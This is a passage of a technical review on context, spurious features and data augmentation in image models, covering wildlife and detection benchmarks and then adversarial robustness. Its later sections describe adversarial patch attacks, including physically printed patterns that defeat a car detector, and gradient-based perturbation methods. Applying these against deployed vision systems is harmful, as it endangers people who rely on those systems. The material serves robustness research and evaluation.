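$$\hat\theta = (\sigma^2 I + M)^{-1} M \beta, \qquad M = \frac1D \sum_{d=1}^{D} \mu_d \mu_d^\top,$$

where $\mu_d$ lists all the attributes of domain $d$, and $\beta$ is $\beta_{\text{rob}}$ followed by a zero for each spurious attribute. If the number of attributes $p$ is larger than $D$, there are at least $p - D$ directions about which $M$ contains no information, and the learned weights are zero along them. On average, a share $1 - D/p$ of the squared length of $\beta$ lies in those directions. The regression therefore gives the habitat too little weight and partly makes up for it with local details that happened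 to accompany the habitat in training.

One measure of the damage is excess risk, the expected squared error on new domains minus that of the best possible linear model. The table gives it in units of $\tau^2\|\beta_{\text{rob}}\|^2$, the variance in the label that comes from the habitat. The last column assumes a variance ratio of 10, 5 habitat dimensions, 500 spurious dimensions and 200 domains.

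| Augmentation | Excess risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None, or generic | at least $\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$ | at least 0.55 |
| Domain-invariant | exactly $\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}$ | 0.91 |
| Targeted | at most $\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(\frac1D + \frac{2(p_{\text{rob}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{rob}})}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$ | at most 0.063 |

Here $p_{\text{rob}}$ is the number of habitat dimensions. The constant $r$ can be any number between 0 and 1 for which $D > 2(p_{\text{rob}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{rob}})/(1-r)^2$. The example uses $r = 0.2$, which requires more than 181 domains.

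The figure of 0.91 means that the model has lost everything it could have learned from the habitat. The habitat's total contribution is 1, and even the best linear model misses 0.09 of it because it has only noisy measurements of the habitat. More domains don't help a model trained this way. With targeted augmentation, the regression has to learn only 5 dimensions instead of 505, so 200 domains are plenty.

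Gao and colleagues also prove a theorem that directly compares targeted augmentation with no augmentation. With these dimensions, it guarantees an advantage only for 240 to 311 domains. However, the separate bounds show an advantage at 200 domains, and in their simulations with 100,000 examples, the gap was also large outside the guaranteed range.

### Wildlife cameras and bird recordings

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on iWildCam and BirdCalls. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs, with 182 classes and 243 training cameras. They assembled BirdCalls from recordings made in Hawaii, the Amazon basin and the north-eastern United States. For BirdCalls, they turned each five-second clip into a picture of its frequencies over time, pasted the bird's call onto a birdless recording from the same region, and varied the picture's colours to imitate different recording levels. The scores below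 are macro F1 on new cameras and microphones, in percent. Macro F1 averages a score for each class that reflects both missed detections and false alarms, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Training | iWildCam | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Mixup | 28.9 | 26.3 |
| LISA (mixup or CutMix of selected pairs) | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Best generic method | 33.3 | 31.8 |
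| Pasting onto any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Pasting onto a suitable background | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Choosing suitable backgrounds added 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls. The gain was probably larger on BirdCalls because the three regions share almost no species, so the background sounds rule out most wrong answers. At the microphones used in training, suitable backgrounds brought no gain (75.6, compared with 76.0 when any background was allowed), so a conventional test would not have shown the advantage.

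Using the species list as a stand-in for habitat works poorly when only one camera has recorded a species. The method can then paste that species only onto frames from the same camera, so the link to the leaning tree remains. This doesn't seem to have mattered much on iWildCam. Gao and colleagues scored 36.7 when they instead used approximate camera locations to paste animals within the same country.

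Pasting onto any background still beat no augmentation by 4.5 points on iWildCam and 5.9 on BirdCalls, so most of the total gain didn't require preserving the habitat. The theory doesn't predict this, because in its linear model, with unlimited images per domain and a variance ratio above 1, randomising the whole background can never beat no augmentation. A model trained without augmentation recovers at least part of the habitat's contribution.

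One likely reason is that real datasets are small. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, randomising everything beat no augmentation when there were few domains, and generic augmentation helped as well. BirdCalls has just 2,089 training clips, and many iWildCam species are rare, so pasting adds variety that the networks need anyway. Another possible reason is that habitat in the linear model contributes something the object can't replace, whereas in a photograph a clear view of the animal usually settles the species, and habitat matters mainly when the animal is blurred, distant or half hidden. Finally, Gao and colleagues applied each augmentation with a probability between 50% and 90%, so even the indiscriminate version left some animals in their original surroundings. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

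Nauen and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where backgrounds from all classes worked slightly better than backgrounds from the object's own class. This may be because ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training pictures per class, so using backgrounds from only one class removes nearly all the variety. iWildCam has 48,021 empty training frames, many of which remain available for a common species. ImageNet classes are also less predictive of where their objects can appear than species are of habitat.

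The gains were smaller for a model that started out stronger. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on iWildCam, targeted augmentation raised its score on new cameras by 2 points, from 43.5 to 45.5, compared with 6.3 points for the ResNet-50 in the main experiment. CLIP without augmentation scored 7 points higher than the ResNet-50 with it, so changing the model helped more than changing the backgrounds. On tumour slides from a new hospital, randomly varying the colour of the tissue stain raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.5% for a small network trained from scratch, but only from 96.0% to 97.1% for CLIP. The stain also colours the tumour cells, so the slide results concern spurious features in general and not context.

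Targeted augmentation requires somebody to know which features are spurious. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, try to avoid this by using unlabelled images from the place where the model will work. Their method describes each image as a sum of wave patterns. The amplitude $\mathcal{A}$ gives the strength of each pattern and the phase gives its position. The method mixes the amplitudes of a labelled image $x_1$ and an image $x_2$ from another domain,

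$$\mathcal{A}(\hat x) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{A}(x_1) + \lambda\,\mathcal{A}(x_2),$$

keeps the phase of $x_1$, and blends the result with an ordinary mixture of the two pictures' pixels. The labelled image takes on some of the other's colours and textures, but its shapes stay mostly in place.

Wang and colleagues report gains of 3.0 points on iWildCam and 6.4 on BirdCalls over generic methods, and better results than the hand-designed augmentations. The method needs no masks. However, it uses unlabelled data from the new domains, which Gao and colleagues' method does not, and adds a stage of pretraining. It also doesn't clearly keep the habitat while removing local details. Preserving the phase keeps the outline of the leaning tree, and Wang and colleagues describe the habitat features as varying under their augmentation.

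### Should a pasted object fit its surroundings?

Research on object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, has produced a similar disagreement. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, started with 1,464 photographs of 20 kinds of object and trained a separate detector for each kind. To get more training data, they pasted up to two objects of the relevant kind into half of the photographs that had none. They compared random positions with positions chosen by a second network:

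1. Draw 200 boxes at random positions in the photograph.
2. For each box, take the surrounding area and blank out the inside.
3. Let the network estimate which kind of object belongs in the gap. It has learned this from photographs in which the real object was blanked out.
4. Paste a boat, for example, into a box where the network gives "boat" a score above 0.8.

On ordinary photographs, average precision over the 20 kinds of object was 58.0% without pasting, 56.9% with pasting at random positions and 62.0% with pasting at chosen positions. For boats, random positions lowered the score from 47.8% to 41.9%, while chosen positions raised it to 53.3%. Birds gained from both, going from 48.8% to 55.1% with random positions and 60.0% with chosen ones, perhaps because birds appear in many settings.

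To find out whether artificial edges caused the problem, Dvornik and colleagues ran two further tests on five kinds of object. In one, they trained the detector with the object only in random surroundings, and average precision fell from 50.7% with ordinary training to 33.8%. In the other, they enlarged each object slightly and pasted it back over itself, which leaves artificial edges but keeps the right context, and average precision was 51.6%. (These averages are calculated from the scores for each kind of object. The article prints 48.7% for ordinary training, which doesn't match those scores.) An extended version, *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), also describes a slight colour change to imitate different lighting, and concludes that neither edges nor lighting explain the drop in precision.

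Two years later, Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, found that random pasting worked well. They trained networks to detect and outline every object in COCO's 118,000 training photographs. To make each new picture, they randomly resized two photographs, pasted some of the objects from one onto the other, and corrected the labels of anything the pasted objects covered. This could put a giraffe among soccer players. By their estimate, 46.8% of the pasted objects moved between indoor and outdoor scenes.

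Across seven models, random pasting raised average precision by 1.3 points for boxes and 0.8 for outlines. On LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, the best model gained 6.1 points for outlines of rare classes.

The amount of data alone doesn't explain why the two teams disagree. Dvornik and colleagues' gain from choosing where to paste objects shrank to 1.3 points when they trained one detector for all 20 kinds of object, which suggests that context-aware pasting matters most when examples are scarce. But random pasting also helped Ghiasi and colleagues most when data were scarce. With a tenth of COCO, it raised box precision by 4.8 points, or 6.9 with less aggressive resizing.

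Differences in the training set-ups are a more plausible explanation. Dvornik and colleagues trained a separate detector for each category. Their boat detector learned what a boat's surroundings look like partly from photographs without boats, and random pasting put boats into half of these. Ghiasi and colleagues left most of the original objects in place, so each picture still showed some objects in their normal settings. They also trained for much longer, up to 576 passes through the data. Neither team tested this explanation, and Ghiasi and colleagues didn't compare random positions with chosen ones. Their results show that pasting can help even when objects don't fit their surroundings, but chosen positions might have helped more, as suitable backgrounds did for the wildlife photographs.

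Both teams tested on photographs with objects in their usual places. A detector that relied on water to find boats would do well on these photographs, so the scores measure how much unsuitable context hurts detection in familiar settings, not how well the detectors work in unfamiliar ones.

### How removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy

The habitat carries information about the label that the animal itself may not provide. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removing a feature can lower accuracy even when the core features determine the label exactly, so that the removed feature adds no information. This happens because there is too little training data, and the model must extrapolate to variations absent from the data.

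Khani and Liang's simplest example has two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the label is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$. The spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$ for some constant $\alpha$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this example, and Khani and Liang assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do.

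- Without $s$, the model learns $\hat y = 2z_1$. It ignores $z_2$, which never varied.
- With $s$, it can split the work and learn $\hat y = z_1 + s$, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2$. Since $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, this is the same as $\hat y = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$.

The correct weight on $z_2$ is 2. The model without $s$ uses 0 and the model with $s$ uses $\alpha$, so removing $s$ makes predictions worse whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4. For a new example with $z_1 = z_2 = 1$, the correct answer is 4. The model without $s$ predicts 2, while the model with $s$ predicts 4 if $\alpha = 2$ and 0 if $\alpha = -2$.

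The general result works in the same way. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights, $\beta^*$ the weights that produce $s$ from the core features, and $\Pi$ the projection onto the directions in which the training data vary. A model with access to $s$ gives it the weight

$$w = \frac{\beta^{*\top}\Pi\theta^*}{1+\beta^{*\top}\Pi\beta^*}.$$

In the unseen directions, this model acts as if the true weights were $w\beta^*$, while a model without $s$ acts as if they were zero. If $\Sigma_u$ is the covariance of the test data in those directions, the difference in squared error is

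$$\text{Error}_{\text{with } s} - \text{Error}_{\text{without } s} = w^2\,\beta^{*\top}\Sigma_u\beta^* - 2w\,\beta^{*\top}\Sigma_u\theta^*.$$

Keeping $s$ helps when this is negative. For that, $s$ and the label must be related in the same direction in the unseen variations as in the training data, and $w$ must not be too large.

Balancing the data doesn't determine whether removing $s$ helps, because the condition depends on all the core features, not just on how often $s$ and the label coincide. Khani and Liang show that removing $s$ can raise or lower the error even if $s$ and the label are independent in both training and testing. They also prove that removing $s$ always reduces the error if an adversary can set $s$ to any value in its range.

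In a second example with two spurious features, removing one raises the other's weight from 2/3 to 1. In Alavi's analysis of multiple shortcuts, the remaining weights never changed, but that analysis assumed plenty of data.

Khani and Liang also ran experiments on three tasks with little labelled data. In the first, a neural network had to read the left digit in a pair, when the right digit matched it 90% of the time. In the second, a neural network had to tell whether a celebrity in a picture was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. In the third, logistic regression, a simpler linear method, had to detect toxic comments, with words such as "gay" or "black" as the spurious feature. In the two picture tasks, the network received the spurious feature as an extra input, so removing it did not change the picture.

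| Accuracy | With the feature | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Digits that differ (10% of pairs) | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| Lipstick, all | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Earrings but no lipstick (3.4%) | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Earrings and lipstick (15.8%) | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Toxic comments, all | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

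Removing the feature lowered average accuracy by about a point or less, but it changed accuracy for individual groups much more. Accuracy rose 26 points for celebrities with earrings but no lipstick and fell 11 points for those with both. Anyone who cares about worst-group accuracy would still remove the feature. On the digits, the difference between the two models shrank as Khani and Liang added training data, which is consistent with the theory.

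Self-training recovers some of the lost accuracy. The model with access to the spurious feature labels many unlabelled examples, and a model without access then learns from these and the original data. In the linear theory, the new model makes the same predictions as the old one on unedited data, but its predictions don't change when $s$ is edited. In practice, it regained all of the lost average accuracy on the digits and roughly half or more on the other two tasks.

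### Recognising the object first, then adding context

All the methods so far fix the role of context during training. People adjust it from one picture to the next, ignoring an odd background when the object is clear and relying on the scene when the object is blurred. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, tested whether networks can do both. They trained 340 networks on objects pasted onto matching colours or scenes, then tested them separately on clear objects on the wrong backgrounds and on objects obscured by blur, fog or other defects on their usual backgrounds.

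Networks that did better on objects with wrong backgrounds did worse on obscured objects, with correlations of −0.94 for coloured backgrounds and −0.88 for scenes. Group DRO and four other methods designed to suppress spurious features improved results on wrong backgrounds, but all five lowered accuracy on obscured objects in the colour dataset, and four of the five did so in the scene dataset. The choice of tests exaggerates the conflict, since a network that used only the background could get a perfect score on the obscured objects. Ying and colleagues recommend keeping object and background information separate inside the network and giving the background a small weight, enough to decide between otherwise similar answers. They trained networks with extra pictures of objects on random backgrounds and of backgrounds alone. This improved results on one test and matched strong baselines on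 the other.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, separate object and context without changing the network. A detector called OWLv2 proposes boxes that may contain an object of any kind, each with a score $w_k$ for how object-like the contents are. The classifier labels each cropped box with confidence $p_k$, and labels the whole picture with confidence $p_F$. The method selects the box with the highest $w_k p_k$ and uses its label if

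$$w_k\,p_k > w_1\,p_F,$$

where $w_1$ is the highest score of any box. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole picture.

When the selected box is also the most object-like one, the rule picks the answer with the higher confidence. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP labels a cropped object "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole picture "car" with 80%, so the context corrects the mistake. In another, CLIP labels the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%, so the rule correctly picks "apple" despite the misleading context.

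The table shows results for a ConvNeXt network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The last column is for a simple control that crops the margins of each picture regardless of where the object is.

| Accuracy | Whole picture | Object crop | Combined | Central crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| CounterAnimal, usual settings | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
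| CounterAnimal, unusual settings | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 13.8% |

The combination matched or beat the whole picture on every dataset in the table, but much of its advantage doesn't come from handling context well. On ObjectNet, the central crop gained nearly as much, so enlarging the object probably explains most of the gain. Locating the object made a large difference only on ImageNet-A. Janouskova and colleagues also attribute part of the gain on ordinary photographs to the general benefit of combining two predictions.

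Context mattered more for SigLIP2, a newer image-text model similar to CLIP. Using only the object crop lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 82.1% to 77.2%, while using the crop and the whole image together raised it to 82.4%. Combining them also helped slightly on photographs of fungi, whose species often depend on their surroundings. A network scored 47.6% with the whole image, 45.0% with the crop and 48.2% with both.

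Poor localisation limits the method. With SigLIP2 on Hard ImageNet, the combination scored slightly lower than the whole image, but it scored higher when Janouskova and colleagues gave the detector the correct class name.

The rule also assumes that a network misled by context will be less confident than one that sees the object clearly. But a network that has learned a strong contextual shortcut can be confidently wrong, and the rule then picks its answer over the correct one. On Spawrious, the generated dog images whose usual backgrounds change at test time, a ConvNeXt scored 37.9% when trained and tested on whole pictures and 94.3% when trained and tested on crops. The combination scored only 83.0%. Where the background is known to mislead, the crop alone is the better choice.

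## Does breaking context correlations protect against attack?

In most tests so far, misleading contexts came from chance or from the design of a benchmark. An attacker can instead compute pixels that cause a mistake. A network that relies less on context should better resist adversarial patches placed beside the object, but there is little reason to expect much protection against norm-bounded attacks, which also change the object's own pixels.

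### What theory predicts

Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value, a number between 0 and 1, by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w_o \cdot x_o + w_c \cdot x_c,$$

where $o$ stands for the object and $c$ for the context. The answer is correct as long as $s$ is positive. A patch that covers a set $P$ of context pixels can lower $s$ by at most $\sum_{i \in P} |w_{c,i}|$. A norm-bounded attack with a limit of $\epsilon$ per pixel value can lower it by at most

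$$\epsilon\,\big(\|w_o\|_1 + \|w_c\|_1\big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose an image has 10,000 object values and 10,000 context values, every weight has size 0.001, and the score is 0.25. A patch over 1,200 context values can lower the score by up to 1.2, and a norm-bounded attack with $\epsilon = 8/255$ can lower it by up to 0.63, so either attack may succeed. If all the context weights were zero and the score were still 0.25, the patch could not lower the score, but the norm-bounded attack could lower it by up to 0.31, which is enough to cause an error. That reduction could be larger in practice, because a model that loses one source of evidence may put more weight on the others.

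Breaking correlations in the training data, however, only makes ordinary scenery useless for predicting the label. It doesn't set the context weights to zero. Training on random beaches and forests doesn't teach a network to ignore patterns that never appear in photographs, and an attacker can use such patterns. Theory therefore predicts partial protection against contextual patches and better protection against natural backgrounds that an attacker has merely selected, since these resemble the training images.

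### A patch in the corner

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tested a purely contextual attack on YOLOv2, an object detector that processes the whole image in one pass. They put a 100-by-100-pixel patch near the top left corner of each 416-by-416 image, covering less than 6% of its area. They kept only images in which no object of the target class overlapped the patch.

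For each of 20 kinds of object, they optimised one patch on half of the images and tested it on the other half. With $m$ equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, they looked for the patch $z$ that solves

$$\max_{z \in [0,1]} \ \sum_x \ell_c\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot z)\big),$$

where $\ell_c$ is the detector's loss for the target class at the places where those objects really are. A successful patch therefore makes the detector miss aeroplanes, for example, anywhere in the picture. Saha and colleagues ignored false detections on the patch itself, so a lower score means that the detector missed real objects.

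The patches lowered mean average precision from 76.9% to 56.2%. Precision fell from 79.3% to 29.7% for aeroplanes but hardly changed for dining tables (77.4% to 77.1%). In a related experiment, a white square, random noise or an out-of-place object in the same corner had almost no effect, so clutter alone does not explain the drop. The attack also lowered precision on street scenes from the driving dataset KITTI, from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

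Saha and colleagues then trained detectors with several defences and optimised new patches against each one:

| Mean average precision | No patch | With patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9% | 56.2% | 20.6 |
| Training on out-of-context objects | 65.7% | 60.4% | 5.3 |
| Penalty on influence from outside the box | 76.1% | 64.8% | 11.3 |
| Small filters in the later layers | 59.6% | 59.6% | 0.0 |
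| Training on patches optimised for 30 steps | 70.5% | 50.5% | 20.0 |
| Training on patches optimised for 2,000 steps | 64.0% | 41.6% | 22.5 |

The out-of-context training set was made by cutting objects out of photographs, pasting them onto other photographs at the same positions and blurring their edges. Training on it shrank the drop in precision under attack from 20.6 points to 5.3, which supports the idea that the patch works through learned context. But it also lowered precision on clean images by 11.2 points, so under attack the detector was only 4.1 points better than the ordinary one. If we average the clean and attacked scores according to how often attacks occur, the defence beats the ordinary detector only when attackers tamper with more than about 73% of images.

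Some of that loss on clean images may be avoidable. Networks trained only on composites lost accuracy on ordinary photographs in studies by Xiao and colleagues and by Nauen and colleagues, and Saha and colleagues appear to have trained on composites alone. Mixing in unedited photographs might recover much of the loss, though it would also bring back some of the correlation. The loss also varied by class. For aeroplanes, the out-of-context detector was as good as the ordinary one on clean images, and the patch lowered its score by only 9 points, compared with 50 for the ordinary detector. For chairs, it scored 20 points lower than the ordinary detector on clean images.

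### Penalising influence from outside the box

The best result under attack came from a change to the loss, with no edited images. For an object of class $c$ with detected box $B$, Saha and colleagues measure how strongly each position $(i,j)$ in an intermediate layer influences the detector's confidence $y^c$:

$$\beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|, \qquad L = -\sum_{(i,j) \in B} \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i',j'} \beta_{i'j'}}.$$

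Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at that position. $L$ is −0.7 if 70% of the influence comes from inside the box, and reaches its minimum of −1 when all the influence does. Training with this extra term barely changed precision on clean images and cut the drop to 11.3 points.

The term has two weaknesses. It depends only on the share of influence inside the box, so a network can improve it by becoming more sensitive to the object without becoming less sensitive to the surroundings. It also measures the effect of tiny changes near an ordinary image, whereas a patch replaces pixels completely. These weaknesses may explain why the penalty left a larger drop than the out-of-context training did.

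Saha and colleagues restricted the architecture by replacing all filters in the later layers with ones that cover a single position, so those layers could no longer carry information across the image. The patch then had no measurable effect, but clean precision fell by 17 points, partly because smaller filters reduce the network's capacity. Even with a patch in place, this detector did worse than the one with the penalty.

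### Printed patterns around a car

Contextual patches also work outdoors, but less well than in edited images. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a YOLOv3 detector that finds cars from above. They compared a patch on the car's roof with three strips laid around the car but not on it.

In edited images, the strips lowered mean average precision from 56.2% to 7.5%, almost as far as the roof patch (6.0%). Strips with a random pattern lowered it to 27.3%, whereas the noise patch in Saha and colleagues' experiment was harmless. One likely reason is that strips right beside a car disturb its outline and immediate surroundings, while a patch in the corner of the image usually does not.

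Woo and Lee then printed the patterns and filmed cars from a height of about 40 metres. In two comparisons with stationary cars in sunlight, the detector kept 25% and 29% of its usual confidence when the patch was on the roof, and 43% and 75% when the strips were around the car. Woo and Lee attribute the difference to the roof patch being more consistently visible. They attacked only one detector and didn't train it to ignore context, so the experiment shows that the threat persists but not whether out-of-context training would reduce it.

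### Random patches are poor practice for optimised ones

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) provides evidence for the gap between random and optimised content. The researchers attacked 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs with an 8-by-8 patch that could go anywhere except the central 10-by-10 region. This is only roughly an attack through context, because many of the objects extend beyond the centre.

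One network had trained on images with randomly placed patches of random pixels. Another had trained on patches optimised for 25 steps against the network itself. The table shows the percentage of test images on which each network failed, as the attacker took more steps to optimise the patch:

| Steps in the attack | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
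| Training on random patches | 54.7% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Training on optimised patches | 16.4% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 57.2% |

Training on random patches seems to prevent almost half of the errors after ten attack steps, but the benefit nearly vanishes after 1,000. Training on optimised patches helps much more, although testing with only 100 steps would still have greatly overstated its benefit.

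The best network in the study trained on patches with optimised positions as well. It failed on 45.1% of images under the strongest attacks, compared with 100% for ordinary training, and its error on clean images was slightly lower (8.8% against 9.7%). Saha and colleagues did not have similar success when they trained detectors on patches. Optimising patches for full-sized photographs takes a lot of computation, and their 2,000-step version took almost six days.

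### Small changes to the whole image

Tests with norm-bounded attacks can show whether ignoring the background brings any wider protection. Ryali and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, to the self-supervised networks that they had trained with changed backgrounds. The table gives accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures:

| | Shorter training | Longer training |
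|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| MoCo-v2 with background swapping | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| BYOL | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| BYOL with random backgrounds | 11.4% | 13.4% |
| SwAV | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| SwAV with random backgrounds | 6.7% | 10.4% |

Changing backgrounds improved accuracy under attack in every case. The largest gain was for MoCo-v2 after full training, from 7.8% to 13.1%. That network scored 72.2% on unattacked pictures, so even this weak attack removed more than four fifths of its accuracy.

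The gains may not come from ignoring the background. Longer training alone raised SwAV's accuracy under attack from 6.0% to 9.1%, a bigger improvement than random backgrounds brought, while its background gap widened slightly from 10.9 to 11.4 points. A model can evidently become more resistant to this attack without relying less on context.

Greater reliance on an object's shape might also contribute. Ryali and colleagues tested the networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Background swapping raised the share of MoCo-v2's decisions that followed shape from 28.8% to 33.4%. Small pixel changes alter fine texture more easily than overall shape, so a network that relies more on shape could be somewhat harder to attack.

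### Why a single step is weak evidence

The fast gradient sign method computes the slope of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the full amount allowed:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

For a linear model, this single step is the strongest attack possible within the limit. For a neural network, the slope can change along the step, so the attack may overshoot. Suppose a change $\delta$ between −1 and 1 gives a loss of $3 + \delta - 2\delta^2$. The slope is positive at $\delta = 0$, so the attack moves to $\delta = 1$, where the loss is 2, down from 3. An attacker taking small steps would stop at $\delta = 0.25$, where the loss is 3.125. A defence that only bends the loss surface near each image can therefore look strong against a single-step attack even though damaging inputs are still nearby and easy to find.

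Projected gradient descent recomputes the slope after each small step of size $\alpha$:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \text{proj}_\epsilon\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_k), y))\big),$$

where $\text{proj}_\epsilon$ moves the result back inside the limit. A good test runs it for many steps from several random starting points, and increases both until accuracy stops falling. It also uses more than one loss function and includes attacks that need no gradients, in case the gradients are misleading.

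An adaptive attack targets the whole system, including any defences. Saha and colleagues tested two simple defences against their corner patches, and adaptive attacks overcame both. The first was a separate network that recognised 98.3% of the patched images. When they optimised the patches to fool that network too, it recognised only 5.5%, and the object detector's precision remained low at 57.7%. The second defence, blurring each image, raised precision under attack from 56.2% to 71.5%, but patches optimised with the blur in place reduced it to 53.3%.

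Attackers have to adapt differently when a defence is random. *Mixup Inference* (2019) describes a defence that mixes each input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. The attacker can't know which images will be chosen, so the adaptive attack averages its changes over many random draws. In the developers' own test, the defence still improved accuracy against this attack.

Both requirements apply to background replacement. An attacker isn't limited to the kinds of images used in training, so the attacker should optimise against the trained network, with enough steps to find patterns that the training never covered. Saha and colleagues optimised patches against their out-of-context detector, but for that defence they report only patches shared across images. Patches made for a single image could be stronger.

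### Mixup and CutMix under attack

Early reports on mixing images looked impressive. Yun and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks with the fast gradient sign method and measured 8.2% accuracy after ordinary training, 24.4% after mixup and 31.0% after CutMix. In *Manifold Mixup* (2018), mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of attack from 36.3% to 71.5%.

The second result should raise suspicion, because mixup appeared to beat a purpose-built defence. The same table lists only 56.1% for a network trained on multi-step attacks. *Manifold Mixup*, whose method mixes activations inside the network as well as images, reports no significant improvement against multi-step attacks. It explains that mixing controls how a network behaves along the lines between training examples, but an attacker can move in any direction. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values to change.

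Later studies often used only the weaker, single-step attack. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) found that this attack was the most common one in the literature, and that the results were inconclusive even so. Methods that blend whole images did best on CIFAR-100, while SaliencyMix, which pastes patches, did best on ImageNet. For attackers with full knowledge of the network, *Region Mixup* (2024) reports only the single-step attack, on the grounds that multi-step attacks are strong enough to make any gains less relevant in practice, which is a good reason not to count such gains as protection.

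Some comparisons combine mixing with adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) reports better resistance to projected gradient descent than other mixing methods, but the network in that test had also trained on attacked images 10% of the time. Mixing alone provided very little protection in a separate experiment on TinyImageNet, where *Puzzle Mix* without attacked images failed on 92.7% of pictures under the single-step attack. Training on attacked images 10% of the time lowered the failure rate to 86.1%.

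### CutMix as a remedy for overfitting

CutMix can help against strong attacks when it is part of adversarial training, but the benefit has little to do with context. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

Networks trained this way suffer from robust overfitting. After a while, accuracy on attacked test images falls even though accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

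Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, combined CutMix with weight averaging. At each training step they updated a second set of parameters,

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta,$$

with $\tau = 0.999$, and used these averaged parameters for testing. Their evaluation combined three multi-step attacks with several restarts each, so an image that resisted them all had withstood at least 3,000 gradient steps.

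On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, CutMix raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 57.5% and accuracy on clean images from 84.3% to 86.1%. A larger network reached 60.1% under attack. Mixup added only 0.9 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that Mixup destroys fine local detail that adversarial training needs because it blends two images, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and preserves the detail in both regions.

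The gain depends on the averaging. Without it, a network trained with CutMix scored about 52.5%, roughly a point below one trained with ordinary cropping. CutMix kept accuracy under attack stable late in training, so the averaging could combine many versions of the network that were equally good but made different mistakes. On 10,000 test images, each of three versions from one training run made about 888 errors that neither of the others made. The need for averaging also helps explain a negative result in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022), which added mixup and CutMix directly to adversarial training, measured 40% to 41% accuracy under a 20-step attack in all four versions, and concluded that direct use doesn't improve robustness.

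Cutout, which blanks out a square without bringing in another scene, was also among the better augmentations in Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison. The benefit therefore doesn't require new combinations of object and context. CutMix can even strengthen a shortcut, as in the UrbanCars experiments, where it tripled the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds. (Whether adversarial training itself changes reliance on backgrounds is a separate matter, which Moayeri and colleagues examined.)

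### When context exposes an attack

Context can also help a defender. If an attack makes a detector label a computer mouse as a boat, the desk and keyboard around it suggest that the label is wrong. A second model could estimate how well each label fits its surroundings and flag those that fit poorly.

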